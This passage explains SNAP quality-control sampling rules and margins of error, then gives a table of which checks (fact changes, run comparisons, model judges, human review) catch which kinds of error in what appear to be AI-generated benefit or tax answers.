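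SNAP's rules also require sampling. The eCFR's *Sampling*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, sets a state's minimum sample at 300 to 2,400 cases a year, depending on its caseload. States must also review a minimum number of denied, suspended or terminated cases, which ranges from 150 to 800. They can't replace a selected household with a more convenient one, which matters because hard-to-reach people may have more complicated circumstances.

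If about 10 percent of cases contain an error, a sample of 300 has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, compared with 1.2 points for a sample of 2,400. The official rate measures dollars instead of cases, so its margin differs. But the bands that determine a state's payment are only two points wide, so chance alone could move a small state from one band to another.

A sample with no errors is also evidence only about the system and rules in use when it was drawn. The company needs another sample when the model version changes or a new year's tax table takes effect.

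### Which check can catch which error

| Kind of error | Changing a fact | Comparing runs or models | Model judge | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented assumption | If the tester thinks of the missing fact | If the answers assume different things | If it traces every fact to the user's words | Yes, especially if the reviewer can ask the user |
| Missed provision | If the tester knows which fact should matter | If another answer includes the provision | If it knows or finds the provision | If the reviewer knows or finds the provision |
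| Outdated parameter | Mainly near a limit that has changed | If another answer uses the current figure | If it has the current table | If the reviewer uses the current table |
| Unreliable source | Rarely | If the answers rely on different sources | If it opens the source and compares it with an official one | If the reviewer does the same |
| Faulty combination or arithmetic | Often, if the mistake distorts the change | Often, unless the answers share the mistake | If it recalculates the result | Yes, if the reviewer recalculates the result |
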